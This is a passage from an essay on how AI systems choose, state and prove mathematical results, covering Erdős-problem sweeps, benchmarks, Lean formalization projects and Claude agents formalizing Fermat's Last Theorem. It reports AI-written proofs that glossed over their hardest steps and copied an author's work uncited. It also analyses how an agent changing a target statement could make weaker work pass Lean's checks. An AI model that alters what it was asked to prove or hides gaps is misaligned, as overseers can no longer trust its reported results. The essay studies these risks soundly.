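Lean would have helped with other disagreements. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051. Four accepted it, and one rejected it because an important step relied on "standard comparison theorems" without details. They never agreed, and the team published the output of another run.

Searching for earlier solutions took longer than checking the proofs. At one point the team counted nine new results, but the number fell as they and outside experts found earlier solutions in the literature, and fell again after they published a first version. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered problem 1089. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. In some cases Aletheia had apparently rediscovered a solution, but the team warns that a model may also reproduce an argument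 from its training data without identifying the source.

### How tractability selects the questions

Nobody in the Gemini study judged problem 652 more worth answering than the other 699. Erdős posed the questions, Bloom collected them, and the software answered the ones it could. Feng and colleagues conclude that the solved problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They think the right expert could easily have settled any of them, except perhaps 1051, and that none of the four new answers was worth a research paper by itself.

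Suppose a list contains 10 important problems and 90 obscure ones, and an AI system can solve one in five of the obscure problems but only one in a hundred of the important ones. It should solve about 18 obscure problems and probably none of the important ones. People posed every problem on the list, but which ones get solved depends far more on what the system can do than on what anyone wanted to know.

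Mathematicians have limited time, and a solved problem attracts some of it. Within a week of the proof for problem 728, AI systems had also solved problems 729 and 401, which can be solved by modifying the same argument. Pomerance wrote a note on the subject, and Sothanaphan worked out a general theorem covering all three problems. The mathematics may well be worth having, but several mathematicians spent part of January on factorials because an AI system had made progress there.

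Published results also lean toward problems that someone has put on a convenient list. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) examined 50 claims of AI help with open problems, 14 of which explicitly concerned Erdős problems. One program, AutoMath, searches for open problems itself, queues candidates and selects which to attempt, as its developer and coauthors describe in *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026).

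A larger experiment used conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work in which contributors record patterns they have noticed. Tsoukalas and colleagues had translated 492 of these conjectures into Lean automatically. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) found that general-purpose language models resolved 147 of them with a budget of $50 per attempt. He says their mathematical significance is uncertain and that most had probably received little attention before.

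### FrontierMath Erdős: choosing the problems first

Bloom had criticized the use of his list as a benchmark because the problems differ so much in difficulty and importance. In September 2026 he and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, released a set of 68 conjectures Bloom had picked in advance. He took only problems whose solution, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He admits the choice is personal. Seven of the problems, for example, concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), a favorite topic of his.

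Bloom also controlled the wording. When a problem was vague, he chose the question that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest one. Fifty statements came from Formal Conjectures, where he selected among the variants. AI drafted the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one. Epoch AI warned at launch that its staff were not Lean experts, that mistakes might remain, and that it was seeking further review.

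In each task, the AI must prove a conjecture or its negation, so the people setting it don't need to know the answer. The statement has no blank that the AI could fill with a trivial answer. One problem is to find how many colors are needed to color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each number.

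Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It has Lean, a computer algebra system and an offline collection of mathematics papers, but no internet access. A separate container runs comparator on the finished proof. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

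The 147 conjectures from the encyclopedia were 30% of that set, and each attempt had a sixth of the budget. The gap is very large, but the experiments differ in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison exactly how much the choice of problems matters.

Astra resolved three more of Bloom's conjectures in less systematic attempts, some with larger budgets. One was problem 1, which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem" and dated to 1931. It concerns sets in which every selection of numbers has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and has a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a maximum below that fraction of 2ⁿ. Finding all five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing,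 compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Bloom had chosen the problems for their difficulty, yet a quarter of them were solved within about two months. Because the problems were selected in advance, a mathematician had said they mattered before anyone knew which ones AI could solve.

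The Lean format also limits which problems can be chosen, because someone has to be able to state the problem with Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them, and the prover has to formalize everything its argument relies on. OpenAI's proof about unit distances, Erdős problem 90, took 18 pages of prose, but a later formalization took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it had to formalize a deep theorem that the prose proof only cited. The benchmark also gives no credit for proving that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, although mathematicians might regard such a proof as settling the matter.

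### First Proof: questions from people's own research

First Proof takes its questions from current research. Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams lead the project, which aims to tell mathematicians and the public what AI can do in research. For the first round, in February 2026, the organizers and their colleagues contributed ten questions that had come up in their own work. They had already solved each one with a proof of at most five pages but had never published the solutions, so a model couldn't have seen the answers.

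The First Proof organizers posted ten questions and released their own proofs a week later. Anyone could take part, and the organizers set no rules about human help and did no formal grading. Harvard University reported that AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* credits OpenAI with about five and Aletheia with six. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the companies' internal efforts did far better than their public models.

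It was hard to tell how much of this the AI had done alone. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had set up exchanges between its internal model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style, and had chosen the best of several attempts at some problems. Choosing the best attempt can require much of the judgment that the test was meant to measure. The company called the work a fast sprint and said its process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be. Some of the submitted proofs were also nearly impossible to check.

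*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organizers ran every test themselves. They accepted only systems built on publicly available models. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer without further contact. Four took part: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro from OpenAI and three academic systems, one each from UCLA, Princeton, and a joint team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. Testing the systems this way settled most of the doubts about human help, but the public-model rule excluded the companies' strongest internal models.

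Mathematicians in fields from computability theory to stochastic equations contributed the new questions, with proofs of up to eight pages. They promised not to work for AI companies while the project ran. Before the test, they tried their candidate problems on several public models. The organizers dropped two problems after the models found quick ways to solve them using existing literature, and the models solved none of the remaining ten. The organizers wanted questions that AI would find hard, whereas the sweeps of the Erdős list favored more tractable ones.

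Thirty referees graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. Seven problems received at least one passing answer, meaning one that needed minor revisions at most. The best answers to two others needed major repairs. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, in metric geometry. According to Howlett, the best system got six or seven problems basically right. One solution, to a problem about a stochastic equation, used an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees.

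The referees often saw proofs that worked out routine steps in great detail but justified the hardest step with a vague appeal to standard arguments. Lean would have rejected such proofs. Problem 2 was a variant of a theorem that the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, had already published. Three systems solved it by adapting his earlier proof, and several of the solutions copied his terminology and even his labels without citing him, which Lean would not have caught. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions."

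Formal statements would make checking easier, but they suit some questions better than others. Problem 3 asks for which probabilities p a certain inequality holds. The contributors' proof covers only p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, although they suspect that the inequality holds up to 1/3. Because the problem doesn't specify the answer, a prover could again just restate the condition. Someone has to decide how much of an answer is enough, and a referee can do that after seeing what the solver proved.

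The six decisions fell as follows in the four cases with the fullest records:

| Decision | Problem 728 | Gemini study | FrontierMath Erdős | First Proof, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Erdős posed it; Barreto tried it | Erdős posed them; the AI's abilities decided which got answers | Bloom | Mathematicians, after tests on public models |
| Writing its formal statement | Forum members settled what it should say | None; the AI interpreted the prose | Contributors to Formal Conjectures, or AI with Bloom's review | None; contributors wrote prose |
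| Choosing intermediate statements | GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle | Aletheia | The AI being tested | The AI being tested |
| Ordering the work | Barreto between problems; AI within one | The team ran the whole list; AI within a problem | One official attempt each; AI within a problem | All ten in one run; AI within it |
| Proving | GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle | Aletheia | The AI being tested | The AI being tested |
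| Accepting the result | Lean, then the forum | Mathematicians | Comparator | Referees and editors |

The third round of First Proof, planned for August to October 2026, also tests proofs. Abouzaid and colleagues write that finding good conjectures and definitions is at least as important as proving results, but that they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do it.

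## Agents that write definitions and statements inside human-led projects

In 2026, AI agents were writing definitions and formal statements in projects that people had started and planned. In one project, an agent corrected statements it was supposed to prove. In another, people wrote their theorems in ordinary prose and an AI system translated them into Lean. In a third, people wrote every definition the main theorem needed, and an AI then added tens of thousands of lines to prove it. Some of those people were unhappy with the result.

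### Brascamp–Lieb: an agent that revises statements

Brascamp–Lieb inequalities limit how large an object can be, given the sizes of its projections. For example, if a solid body casts shadows on a floor and two adjoining walls, the square of its volume is at most the product of the areas of the three shadows. A box with sides a, b and c reaches this limit, since (abc)² = ab × bc × ca. In November 2025 a mathematician on the Numina-Lean-Agent team posted a preprint with explicit bounds for a much more general family of these inequalities. Liu and colleagues used the preprint to test their agent on research mathematics.

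The mathematician, a Lean expert and the agent worked on the preprint on and off for less than two weeks and produced more than 8,000 lines of Lean. They used a blueprint because Claude Code, the underlying coding agent, often chose poor formulations and got stuck when asked to prove the final theorem directly. The two people could edit the blueprint and write hints. The agent could also strengthen an assumption, reword a statement or insert new lemmas in the blueprint if Lean's error messages suggested that a step was wrong, vague or too large. It introduced about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems on its own.

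If nobody knows whether a statement is true, a conventional prover can try to prove both it and its negation. Numina-Lean-Agent sometimes found during a proof attempt that a statement it was given was false, and then rewrote it.

The paper's example is a lemma about dimension 0, where the whole space is a single point. The lemma claims that a certain constant is at most a product of several factors. The last factor is the size of a linear map raised to the power β/2, where β can be any number that isn't negative. In dimension 0 every linear map has size 0, so if β is positive, the last factor is 0 and so is the whole product. The constant on the other side is 1, by the usual formula for such constants, so the lemma would claim that 1 is at most 0. If β is 0, the last factor is 0⁰, which Lean defines as 1, and the inequality holds. The agent therefore added one hypothesis:

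```
(hβ_empty : β = 0)
```

A comment in the code marks the hypothesis as an addition and gives the reason. The correction was useful because mathematicians rarely think about dimension 0 when they write an inequality, but the Lean version covers it unless someone excludes it. The paper's main theorem excludes dimension 0, so the new hypothesis did not weaken that result.

Sometimes people had to change the formulation to suit the agent. In one case the agent failed completely because of a conversion between Lean's types for real numbers and nonnegative real numbers, a distinction informal mathematics hardly makes. The agent finished the proof after the team revised the workflow to handle the conversions in advance.

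### When a change replaces the question

If the agent had instead added the assumption β = 0 to the main theorem for every dimension, Lean would have accepted a proof of that theorem too. But the theorem would have covered only one value of β, while the original allows any value that meets its other conditions.

A counterexample shows that a statement has to change, but not how to change it. For example, the claim that n² > n for every natural number n fails for 0 and 1. An agent could add the condition n ≥ 2, weaken the conclusion to n² ≥ n, or restrict the claim to n = 10. Each version is true and easy to prove. The last is almost useless, but the choice between the other two depends on why someone wanted the inequality. The first is right if a later argument needs n² to be strictly larger, and the second is right if it needs a bound for every n.

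The rest of the proof tests a repaired lemma, because Lean rejects any step that the new version is too weak to support. No later step tests the target theorem, so somebody has to compare its new version with the old one.

Lean could do part of that comparison. A project could require any agent that changes a target to prove that the new version implies the old one, so nothing is lost. If the old version is false, the agent could prove that instead and give an example that meets all the new hypotheses, to show that the new theorem isn't vacuous. A person would then have to judge only whether the excluded cases matter. The dimension 0 case plainly doesn't, but for Erdős problem 728, several people needed days to agree on which cases mattered. If the agent can supply neither proof, it has proved a different, perhaps easier, statement, which people should treat as partial progress at most.

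Changes to definitions are harder to notice. The main Brascamp–Lieb theorem uses several terms that the project had to define, such as `IsMetricPercep`, `EssentialRank` and `Acuity`. Liu and colleagues count the agent's 70 new definitions, lemmas and theorems together and don't say how many of them appear in the main theorem's statement, so their paper doesn't show how much of the theorem's meaning the agent supplied.

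### AxiomProver: from prose to Lean statements

In the next case people wrote no Lean statements at all. Biswal, Ono and Zhang (2026), in *Chebyshev Quotients, Demazure Multiplicities, and Dyck-Path Models*, study a sequence of polynomials that begins with 1 and 1. Each later polynomial is the previous one minus x times the one before that, so the next two are 1 − x and 1 − 2x. The paper divides products of these polynomials by powers of one of them and expands the result as a series. For example:

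(1 − x)³ / (1 − 2x) = 1 − x + x² + x³ + 2x⁴ + 4x⁵ + ...

The coefficients of such series give the answers to counting questions in representation theory, a branch of algebra. The first theorem states that for each quotient in a certain family, the series either stops or has positive coefficients from some point on. In the example, they are positive from x² onward. Two more theorems describe the coefficients by counting paths that stay inside a strip, along with related objects.

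Axiom Math's AxiomProver formalized all three theorems in two tasks, according to an appendix. In the first, the authors gave it the first theorem in ordinary language and told it which version of Lean to use. It returned the formal statement in `problem.lean` and the proof in `solution.lean`. In the second, they gave it the other two theorems, also in ordinary language, and its own earlier output. Lean accepted the results of both tasks, and the authors did not write or repair the proofs.

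According to the appendix, the authors had already formulated each theorem in detail, and AxiomProver "was not being asked to choose the main theorems" or to settle how the paper was organized. The authors also wrote the prose without AI. The abstract is less careful, since its claim that AxiomProver "autonomously produced" the theorems could suggest that AxiomProver thought of them.

So people chose what to claim, and AxiomProver translated the claims into Lean. According to the appendix, Lean's type checker accepted the files, but the appendix doesn't describe anyone comparing the Lean statements with the prose. The authors write that turning Lean files into a paper requires understanding the formal script, so they may well have noticed any bad translation. An independent comparison would be better evidence, since two of the three authors work at Axiom Math, and anyone can make one because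 the files are public. Comparator could confirm that `solution.lean` proves the statement in `problem.lean`, but that wouldn't be an independent comparison with the prose, because AxiomProver wrote both files.

Some mistakes in translating the theorems would have been more likely to get past Lean than others. "Positive from some point on" means that there is a number R such that every coefficient after the Rth is positive. If a translator puts the two parts in the wrong order, the statement becomes that for every R, some later coefficient is positive. That means only that infinitely many coefficients are positive, which could be true even if every second one were negative. This weaker statement follows from the real theorem, so Lean would accept a proof of it. The counting theorems are safer because they claim that two numbers are equal. If AxiomProver had defined the paths wrongly, the numbers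 would probably have differed, and it could not have proved the theorem.

People can check the formal statements without writing them. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a library of formalized research papers in economics and computation. The library puts each paper's main statements in a separate file for people to review. The project took over 2,000 prompts to the coding agent Codex in about six weeks, and one lesson was that people matter most where informal mathematics becomes formal statements. Codex drafted the paper's account of this work from its own session logs.

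### Sphere packing: people write the plan

The sphere-packing problem asks how much of a space equal balls can fill without overlapping. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved it for dimension 8. The best arrangement centers the balls on a regular grid called the E₈ lattice and fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. In March 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan, then a visiting student, began formalizing the proof. According to a Lean community history of the project, Viazovska wrote the first blueprint and contributors later modified it extensively.

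People wrote the target statement and all its definitions before the AI became involved, as Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, explain. The statement fits on one line:

```
theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem : SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density
```

A reader has to follow several definitions to understand the theorem's statement. A packing is a set of centers and a positive distance r, with any two centers at least r apart and a ball of radius r/2 around each center. The density is the share of a large region that the balls fill, in the limit as the region grows. The sphere-packing constant is the least upper bound of this density over all packings. If the definition of a packing had allowed only centers on a lattice, the same line would have been a much weaker theorem, known since the 1930s.

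*A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) describes an early formalization of a theorem about primes in which the definition of "prime" was so wrong that no number satisfied it. Formalizers try to catch such errors by testing a definition on many examples. Hariharan told DeDeo and Duede that this is "certainly not foolproof", and that some bugs appear only when someone tries something very bizarre or very deep.

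By February 2026 the project had about 20,000 lines of Lean. DeDeo and Duede counted about 1,362 declarations (named definitions, lemmas and theorems), compared with 12 theorems and propositions in Viazovska's paper. The main gap concerned her "magic" function. In 2003 Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown that any function with certain properties gives an upper limit on packing density, and Viazovska found one whose limit equals the density of the E₈ packing. She built it from two parts, each a sum of integrals along paths in the complex plane. Contributors had defined both parts in Lean, using rectangular paths because Mathlib already had the theorem they needed for rectangles. They had not yet proved that the Fourier transform leaves one part unchanged and reverses the sign of the other.

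Gauss, the autoformalization system from Math Inc., took the blueprint and the existing code and completed the proof in five days. The project grew to about 80,000 lines, which a cleanup reduced to 60,000. Gauss proved the missing facts about the Fourier transform. It also proved a general result about modular forms (highly symmetric functions used in the proof) that was planned in the blueprint but not strictly needed for the theorem.

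Gauss also added many small definitions. A person would normally have written most of these directly into the proofs or supplied lemmas that let other people use them, but Gauss did neither. Some of its proofs were hundreds of lines long, while others proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 or repeated special cases of theorems already in Mathlib. Hariharan and colleagues, who include a Math Inc. employee, found it easier to generate the proof than to clean it up.

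### How the contributors responded

The team had welcomed AI. Several companies had asked the project for problems on which to test their products, and the team accepted AI-written code after revising it to meet its standards. Math Inc. had contributed openly in November 2025. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) reports that the company then stopped communicating and worked in secret. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute that advised the project on AI policy, writes that Hariharan came to his office looking pale after learning what the company was doing. Another mathematician, Matt Ballard, called the company's conduct a "drive-by proving."

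The contributors worried about credit, since Gauss had relied on almost two years of work, mostly by people early in their careers. They worried more that the company would declare the project finished. Nobody had doubted that Viazovska's theorem was true, so Avigad calls the formalization by itself "close to worthless." The contributors had wanted to revisit her results, understand them better, and build libraries for later work. If everyone thought the project was over, people would have little reason to turn Gauss's code into something others could use.

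Math Inc. then agreed to share the credit and help improve the code. Its announcement, *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), says only that the company "helped" verify the result. By March, Avigad described the community as cautiously optimistic, though Scientific American reported a muted response from mathematicians. Meanwhile, Gauss had formalized the corresponding theorem in dimension 24 without further input from the team. In *Scaling up autoformalization*, Lichtman (2026) describes that work as "end-to-end" and says it took about a week.

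This case is awkward for anyone who hopes to control AI through formal statements. Gauss proved exactly the theorem people had stated, from definitions people had written, but the contributors were still upset. They also wanted reusable lemmas and time to learn from the proof, which the statement did not guarantee. They had planned to control those things by choosing the intermediate statements and the order of work, but Math Inc. took over both choices when it ran Gauss alone.

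The statement also doesn't specify which proof to formalize. DeDeo and Duede argue that a formal proof verifies a particular human argument only if it follows that argument's main steps and reaches the same conclusion. In April, Hariharan and colleagues were still investigating how closely Gauss's code matched the intended proof. The blueprint itself used a later argument by Seewoo Lee in place of part of Viazovska's.

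The people who run the project still control what happens to the code. *Sphere Packing in Lean*, the project's page on the Lean package index Reservoir, lists four human maintainers and a rule that a reviewer must approve every contribution. But reviewing 60,000 lines takes much more work than reading a one-line theorem and a page of definitions.

The six decisions fell as follows in the three projects:

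| Decision | Brascamp–Lieb | Chebyshev quotients | Sphere packing, dimension 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The team, from a member's preprint | The paper's authors | Viazovska and Hariharan |
| Writing its formal statement | People and the agent | AxiomProver, from the authors' prose | People |
| Choosing intermediate statements | People and AI in the blueprint; the agent added more | AxiomProver | People in the blueprint; Gauss in the gaps |
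| Ordering the work | People assigned gaps; the agent chose steps within them | Authors set two tasks; AxiomProver within each | The project's leaders, then Math Inc. and Gauss |
| Proving | Mostly the agent, with human hints | AxiomProver | People, then Gauss |
| Accepting the result | Lean; people were still simplifying the code | Lean; the paper reports no human check of the translation | Lean; people were still reviewing the code |

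### What users hand over and what they keep

The sphere-packing team's wishes seem to be common among people who formalize mathematics. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 31 of them in late 2025. Of the 27 who gave usable answers about how they wanted to work, about 70% wanted AI to automate core parts of formalization, but only 41% mentioned using it to discover proofs. Two-thirds wanted to keep high-level creative or strategic control, and another 15% did not want to use AI.

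In mid-2025, the researchers also gave seven participants six problems with informal proofs. Participants had to write both the statements and the proofs in Lean, using AI tools for three of the problems and working without them on the other three. AI raised the chance of a correct answer by about 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 50) but had no clear effect on the time taken.

Five of the seven did most of the formalizing themselves. They used AI to search for existing lemmas and complete repetitive code, and they often rejected its suggestions. One liked to start names and definitions themselves because this "gives me greater control over the shape and feel of a project." Another divided the work much as Tao does. This person was happy to hand over a whole proof if it was short and ran quickly, but disliked having AI write too much because it became hard to keep track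 of how the code worked.

A sixth participant, who had little experience with Lean or mathematics, pasted problems into chatbots, passed Lean's error messages back, and solved only one problem. Given that inexperience, the poor result may have had little to do with delegation. The seventh used nine tools. On one problem, they had an AI write the entire proof, then deleted nearly all of it and wrote a much simpler one mostly by hand.

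In the same study, one participant got a statement wrong. The problem was to find all solutions of 12x ≡ 9 (mod 15), meaning the whole numbers x for which 12x − 9 is a multiple of 15. The answer is every number of the form 5n + 2. The participant proved that every solution has this form, but not that every number of this form is a solution. The proof was valid, but a human grader marked the answer wrong because it covered only half of the question.

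Both parts of the study were small, and few, if any, of the seven participants were expert mathematicians. Collins and colleagues finished collecting data before coding agents became popular. Their participants mostly saw one suggestion at a time and could reject a definition before anything depended on it. The sphere-packing contributors could not do this with Gauss, which had built a complete proof on its definitions before they could review them.

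## Fermat's Last Theorem: people wrote one line

In August 2026, a small team at Anthropic gave its model Claude far less to start from than the sphere-packing team gave Gauss. According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote a one-line statement of the theorem but no other Lean and no mathematics. Claude agents working in parallel wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements, and proved them. After eleven days they had a complete proof with 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the proof files. It was about 13 million lines long, including 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate.

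Anyone can check the proof, because the code is public, but it is much harder to check how the agents produced it. The timeline and the claim that people wrote no mathematics come from Anthropic, which sells access to Claude. Claude also chose most of the excerpts from the agents' reasoning that the timeline quotes. A second account comes from DAPLab (2026), a lab at Columbia University. It isn't independent either, because Tianyi Peng, who began the project, belongs to the lab and works at Anthropic.

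### A published proof to follow

The agents didn't have to discover a proof. They followed a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor of the argument by Wiles and Taylor, which is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some positive whole numbers and a large enough prime p. These numbers define an elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), called the Frey curve.
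2. Points on an elliptic curve can be added together. Symmetries of the algebraic numbers permute the points that give zero when added to themselves p times, and mathematicians call this action the curve's mod p representation. Work by Barry Mazur shows that the Frey curve's representation is irreducible, meaning that it does not contain a smaller one.
3. Wiles's argument shows that the Frey curve is modular, so its arithmetic matches that of a modular form. This part starts from a theorem of Langlands and Tunnell about the prime 3, and switches to the prime 5 when 3 doesn't work.
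4. Ken Ribet's "level lowering" theorem then produces a modular form of a very restricted kind, with weight 2 and level 2 (two numbers that describe its symmetry). No form of that kind exists, so the solution can't exist either.

It is enough to consider exponent 4 and odd prime exponents, because a solution for any multiple of an exponent gives one for that exponent. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate formalization project at Imperial College London, notes in his blog post Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Anthropic's main argument works only for primes from 17 up. Others had already formalized the theorem for the odd "regular" primes, which include every odd prime below 37.

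People had also supplied code. The first reduction follows the Imperial project's blueprint, and the agents adapted 106 files from that project and the one on regular primes. They built everything on Mathlib, which also contained a formal statement of the theorem to compare with theirs.

The 106 files are less than 0.2% of the 60,474 in the finished proof, but this understates how much the agents inherited. The adapted code includes some of what the modularity argument needs, and mathematicians had spent decades working out the route to the proof. The agents also drew on the model's memory of the literature. On day 5, for example, one tried to recall why a step of the Taylor–Wiles argument needs special care at the prime 5, partly remembered several papers, and then worked out the reason itself.

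### How Prove2Me divides a proof

Claude's first attempts at the theorem failed. Anthropic reports that the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), they duplicated work and no longer knew which results depended on which. The successful run used software based on Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia had developed with collaborators.

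*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps every statement separate from its proofs. Each theorem has a card containing the formal statement with `sorry` in place of a proof, the definitions it needs, and a plain-language description. Nobody can edit a statement once it is published.

A proof may import other cards, including ones that nobody has proved yet. Such a proof is called a proof-sketch, and it establishes its theorem on the condition that the imported statements are true. For the earlier example, that 6 divides n³ − n, a sketch would look roughly like this:

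```
import Theorems.Thm_two_dvd
import Theorems.Thm_three_dvd

theorem solution (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := by
  have h2 := two_dvd n
  have h3 := three_dvd n
  omega
```

The platform can accept this file while both imported cards are still open. One agent can then prove that 2 divides n³ − n while another proves that 3 does, and neither has to read the sketch. Once both proofs are submitted, the platform marks the original theorem as proved. An agent can also submit a disproof, so the others know not to try to prove a false statement.

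The imports link the cards into a graph with the main theorem at the top. According to Anthropic, this structure helped the Fermat run in three ways. Agents used the graph to decide which proofs to attempt next, so they did not have to keep the whole project in memory. Lean had less to compile, because an agent working on one card needed only the statements that card imported, not their proofs. Agents could search the descriptions for results that others had already proved.

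We can't tell from the failed attempts how much of the success was due to the platform. Anthropic doesn't say how many there were, how long they lasted, or whether they used the same model. They also contributed about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting boilerplate. That is roughly 700,000 lines, so the proof apparently took more than eleven days of work. Chen and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the platform from that of better models in the data from their own smaller projects.

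The platform's designers intended people to review more than one line. On Prove2Me, a person who proposes a project normally has to confirm the main theorem, the definitions it rests on, and a list of milestone lemmas, one statement at a time. For people who can't read Lean, an AI agent that sees only the code translates it back into ordinary mathematics, which they compare with the source. Chen and colleagues write that dividing a theorem into milestones still depends on human judgment. In the Fermat run, Claude agents divided the theorem, and Anthropic doesn't report that anyone approved the milestones. By contrast, people reviewed ninety statements in a formalization of the Poincaré conjecture.

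### How the agents ran the project

People did occasionally comment on priorities. Anthropic quotes two of Peng's instructions, "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon." (The Jacobian is a geometric object built from a curve, and Mazur's and Ribet's arguments both use it.) Peng had to understand the plan to write these messages, but left the agents to decide how to carry it out. Anthropic doesn't say when the messages were sent, but on day 5 several agents described finishing a result of Mazur's as the aim of the day, so the second message may have had some effect.

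A human reviewer also remarked on which of Mazur's two arguments the agents had used. An agent reread the statements on day 6 and agreed. The agents had already proved the result by then, so the remark doesn't seem to have guided them.

The agents made most of the other decisions about what to do and when. They rated unproved statements by how long they expected the proofs to take, and their estimates were often wrong. On the morning of day 5, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, but they finished it that evening. On day 10, an agent finished a step rated "weeks" in two hours and sixteen minutes, mainly because it had already proved the hard part in another form.

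One agent had estimated that a lemma about elliptic curves would take days. On day 4 another agent saw that the proposed proof needed Ribet's level lowering, which the project expected to take months. The second agent found a shortcut for the Frey curve, using a number attached to the curve called its discriminant. The exponent of 2 in the discriminant is 2pk − 8, where p is the prime exponent in Fermat's equation and k is a whole number. This can't be a multiple of p, since 8 isn't. But the lemma covered a wider class of curves, and the shortcut didn't work for all of them.

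Here somebody had to choose between a general lemma that would take months and a special one that was enough for Fermat's Last Theorem. The timeline doesn't record what happened to this lemma, but in the finished proof the agents proved Mazur's, Ribet's and the other deep theorems only in the cases they needed.

The plan also changed on day 7, when the number of proved theorems on Anthropic's chart fell. The chart counts only theorems that the final result depends on, and according to its caption, the drop was "a rewiring of that dependency tree, not lost work." If agents replace one proof-sketch with another, theorems used only in the old sketch are no longer counted, although their proofs are still valid. By the end, the agents had proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,511 of them.

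Anthropic doesn't say what prompted the rewiring or who decided on it. It is the most visible change of plan in the run, and the timeline explains it only in the caption.

Agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. These checks saved effort but weren't needed to keep the final theorem correct. At 10:10 am on day 9, an agent noticed that a statement was false as written. The agents corrected it and proved the whole branch that depended on it before 1 pm.

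The reviewers made mistakes too. On day 11 one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. That evening, about 90 minutes before the end of the run, an agent rechecked its approval of a different lemma after another agent objected, found that it had been wrong, and decided to post a correction. It had assumed that two maps must be equal if they agree after multiplication by r. This fails for much the same reason that 1 o'clock and 7 o'clock are different times but both become 2 o'clock when doubled.

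These examples show that the agents could catch one another's errors. Readers can't tell from them how many errors got through review and led to wasted work, because Claude chose most of the excerpts and Anthropic gives no overall count.

People could not have done this reviewing at the speed of the run. The agents proved nearly 2,700 theorems a day, or almost two a minute. A person could set a priority or stop the run, but approving each intermediate statement would have slowed it down enormously.

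### From 29,511 proofs to one theorem

The platform marked the main theorem as proved just after 10 pm on August 17. When someone on the team asked whether the whole theorem was now formalized, a Claude agent answered that it was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check."

The agent was right to be careful, because the platform had checked each proof only against the statements it imported. If the proof of statement A imports B and the proof of B imports A, each proof can pass its check even though neither statement has been proved. The recheck therefore had to confirm that the graph contained no such circles, and also that each proof matched its card and used only permitted axioms.

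The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the next morning, then built them as a single Lean project the following day. That build would have failed if the final theorem had used any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. The build also derived Mathlib's statement of the theorem from the team's own one-line version. The team then ran comparator and nanoda on the released files, using small published patches to make nanoda faster. Both accepted the proof.

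### Buzzard's response

Anthropic sent the proof to Buzzard, who compiled the code and ran comparator himself, and it passed. On a 96-core machine, the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. His test is the best outside evidence that the theorem is proved, but it can't show how much help the agents had.

He was excited by the result but wrote on Xena that mathematically it "tells us essentially nothing". He was already 99.9% sure that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was right, and most number theorists were completely sure. As far as he could tell, the agents had followed the early literature faithfully and added nothing to it.

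He thinks the result shows much more about what AI can formalize. If a group of agents can work through thousands of pages in eleven days, he expects mathematicians will soon formalize new research as they produce it. Refereeing should then become less painful, and papers that rely on results "known to the experts" would have to state what they assume. He also wants machines to check the Langlands program, a large body of work connecting number theory with symmetry, because he suspects that some of its arguments are incomplete.

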